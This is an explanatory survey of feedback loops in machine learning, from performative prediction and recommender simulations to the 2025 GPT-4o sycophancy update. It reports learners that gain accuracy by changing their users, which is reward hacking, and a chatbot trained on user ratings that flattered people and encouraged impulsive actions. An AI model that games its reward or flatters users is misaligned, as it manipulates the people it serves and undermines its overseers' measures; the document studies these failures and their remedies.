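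Retraining converged in a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and failed to converge when it was large. With two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one at low $\varepsilon$, but the models oscillated at high $\varepsilon$. Perdomo and colleagues also tried updating the model by one small step per round. This converged for small $\varepsilon$ even though none of those values met the theoretical condition for that method, so the guarantees seem conservative. However, the simulated applicants follow a formula, so the simulation can't show how sensitive real borrowers are.

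### Learners that profit from changing their users

The optimal coin forecaster lowers its error partly by making the coin easier to predict. Similarly, a news recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, or by narrowing the interests of those who stay. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider such behaviour a form of cheating, because "the algorithm changed the task rather than solving it as intended".

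A learner trained only to do well on its next prediction should not pick up this strategy, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. They found that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" mainly studies population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The paper uses two small tests to check whether learners would sacrifice present performance to change their future data.

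In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the error in the next round.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward.

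| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect every time and receive −0.5 per round, although constant cooperation would give it 0.

Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Under population-based training with large populations, learners often sacrificed present performance for later gains, and more frequent selection made this more common.

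One explanation is that selection judges learners over several rounds, which is long enough for cooperation in one round to raise a learner's reward in a later one. But learners also cooperated when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it has a higher reward and selection copies it. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, could also fail without any selection among learners. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time although it was set to ignore future rewards. It mostly repeated its own moves, so it was mainly comparing the rewards for cooperating after cooperation with those for defecting after defection.

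A company that tests recommenders on users, launches the winner and then tests variants of it is running a similar selection process by hand. If each user stays with one version for months, a version could win by making its users more predictable. Long tests reveal users' slow reactions to a recommender, but if the measure of success is poor, they could also reward recommenders for causing those reactions.

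Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping" as a remedy. It rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits the next one. Bing's random assignment of page views similarly kept slow reactions out of its tests, which would be an advantage here. In the small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level, although learners in a population of ten still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when selection took place every round.

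Swapping did not work well on a simulated news site where showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users' loyalty to the site depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. When learners of the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60 per cent.

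Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated readers' reactions, so the simulation isn't evidence that real news sites change their readers in the same way. The experiments do show that a learner's objective alone doesn't determine whether it exploits its influence. A recommender that changes its users to raise its accuracy is an example of both reward hacking and distributional shift, which Amodei and colleagues had treated as separate problems.

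### Predictions that come true because people follow them

Accuracy can also rise without any selection for it. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a service that estimates house prices, using the Boston housing dataset. Buyers and sellers see the estimate and follow it with probability $p$. If they do, they agree on a price scattered around it, with a variance $s$ times the model's error variance. Each new price replaces the oldest one in the data, and the service retrains regularly.

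Khritankov measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in prices that the model explains, on sales held back from training. It rose towards a perfect 1.0 when most people followed the estimates closely. This happened because the held-back prices also came from people who had seen the estimates, not because the model had become better at judging houses. The model's influence on prices therefore raised its score on this standard test, which makes the score a self-amplifying objective by the definitions in this history.

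The Swedish banks' valuation network could in principle have had the same problem. Khritankov suggests running a simple model alongside the main one, because the simple model's accuracy should not improve over time. If it does, people may be following the predictions, though the market could also have become easier to predict for other reasons. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents a method for detecting changes that predictions cause in the data.

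Khritankov cites Sculley and colleagues, Bottou and colleagues, and Amodei and colleagues. He credits the 2013 Bing paper with the observation that briefly popular ads may gain permanent dominance. His wording is close to that of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so he probably took the mistaken credit from that paper.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) proved conditions under which a model's errors shrink to zero or spread without limit. If everybody follows the predictions ($p=1$), each round multiplies the error variance by the scatter $s$, so $s$ is roughly the gain. In tests on synthetic data, errors shrank towards zero with $p=1$ and $s=0$, and kept growing with $p=1$ and $s=3$. They stayed about the same with $p=0.1$ and $s=0.9$, because most of the data still came from outside the loop. In *Positive feedback loops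 lead to concept drift in machine learning systems*, Khritankov (2023) also derived conditions for a loop from how often people use predictions and how closely they follow them.

Recommending items at random does not necessarily stop a feedback loop that changes users' interests. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rises after each click and falls each time the item is shown but not clicked. The user's interests became more extreme under Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, and did so more slowly when the system chose every item at random. Random noise in the user's interests did not prevent this. Interests stayed within a limit only when the user sometimes lost interest and started afresh. Exploration helps a system collect missing data, but in this simulation the data were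 already accurate and the loop acted by changing the user.

### Several learners that retrain together

Despite their titles, these papers mostly study one model and its users, not loops between systems. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend performative prediction to any number of learners. They define a matrix

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\mu_i}$$

where $a_{ij}$ measures how strongly learner $j$'s model disturbs learner $i$'s training, and $\mu_i$ is the curvature of learner $i$'s loss. Each entry is thus a limit on the gain from one learner to another. Retraining settles if the spectral radius of the matrix is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which the whole network amplifies a deviation per round in the long run.

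The two investment companies from the discussion of technical debt give

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The radius is 1.2, so retraining is not guaranteed to settle, although either company alone would have a gain of only 0.6. If the second company did not affect the first, the upper right entry would be zero and the radius would fall to 0.6. An error could still pass from the first company to the second, but not back.

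Earlier conditions for retraining to settle combined all influences between learners into one number, and could fail even when retraining would settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro work out a simple case in which 25 learners form a ring and each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.5. The older measure is 0.5 × √25, or 2.5, which gives no guarantee. The spectral radius is 0.5, which is below 1, so retraining settles.

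In some constructed systems just above the threshold, every learner that sees only local information keeps losing, whatever its training method. This supports Sculley and colleagues' warning that a team may be unable to solve a hidden loop from its own log. These systems are worst cases, and engineers would have to measure influences between teams or companies to use the threshold. The result also assumes that each learner's loss is strongly convex, which generally fails for neural networks.

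The threshold would not have alerted Bottou's red team, whose recommendations had settled, but on the wrong item.

### Evidence from live systems

The clearest evidence from a live system of a model that settled too early comes from the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform. Luo and colleagues explain the result with an "inaction zone", in which users' ordinary behaviour was not enough to make the recommender change. On this account, the recommender was stable but not optimal until the campaign forced it to explore.

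Live tests also provide evidence that learners affect each other through shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment on a large recommender in which one group of users received more recently published content. Their clicks also helped train the control group's recommender, which biased the comparison. Zheng and Zhao add that a new model tested on a small share of traffic may never gather enough data, make items go viral or give creators a reason to adapt, though it would do all three after a full launch.

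These cases support the engineers' worries about missing data and interacting learners, but they involve engagement and the accuracy of tests, not the kind of accidents Amodei and colleagues had in mind. Work on longer-term changes still relies heavily on simulation. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulated users who followed recommendations at a fixed rate consumed a narrower range of items over time with every recommender and dataset tested.

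### A flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. Its training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

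A self-amplifying objective fits this case best among the kinds of loop that engineers had described before 2016. A model can get higher ratings by flattering people, without giving better answers. OpenAI also used such ratings in the small A/B test before the launch, so the test had the same weakness as the training signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the test liked it.

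However, a feedback loop needs a second round of training, on data that the first model influenced. OpenAI did not report training a later version on ratings of the flattering one, and it withdrew the update within days. A single round of training on a fixed set of old ratings could have produced the same flattery. On this reading, the ratings were a poor measure, like bleach use as a measure of cleaning, and OpenAI optimised for them only once.

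This fits the published account better. OpenAI's planned remedies also concern measurement, since they include tests for flattery and more weight for testers' judgement. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) rejects the idea that performative prediction is merely Goodhart's law renamed. The GPT-4o case also illustrates the difference, because it fits Goodhart's law even if the model never changed the data for its successor.

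A loop could have developed if OpenAI had kept the update and continued to train on new ratings. Users who liked flattery might have stayed and rated more answers while others left, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small change of this kind would have affected many people. But reward hacking explains the incident as OpenAI describes it, without any of the ideas missing from the 2016 paper.
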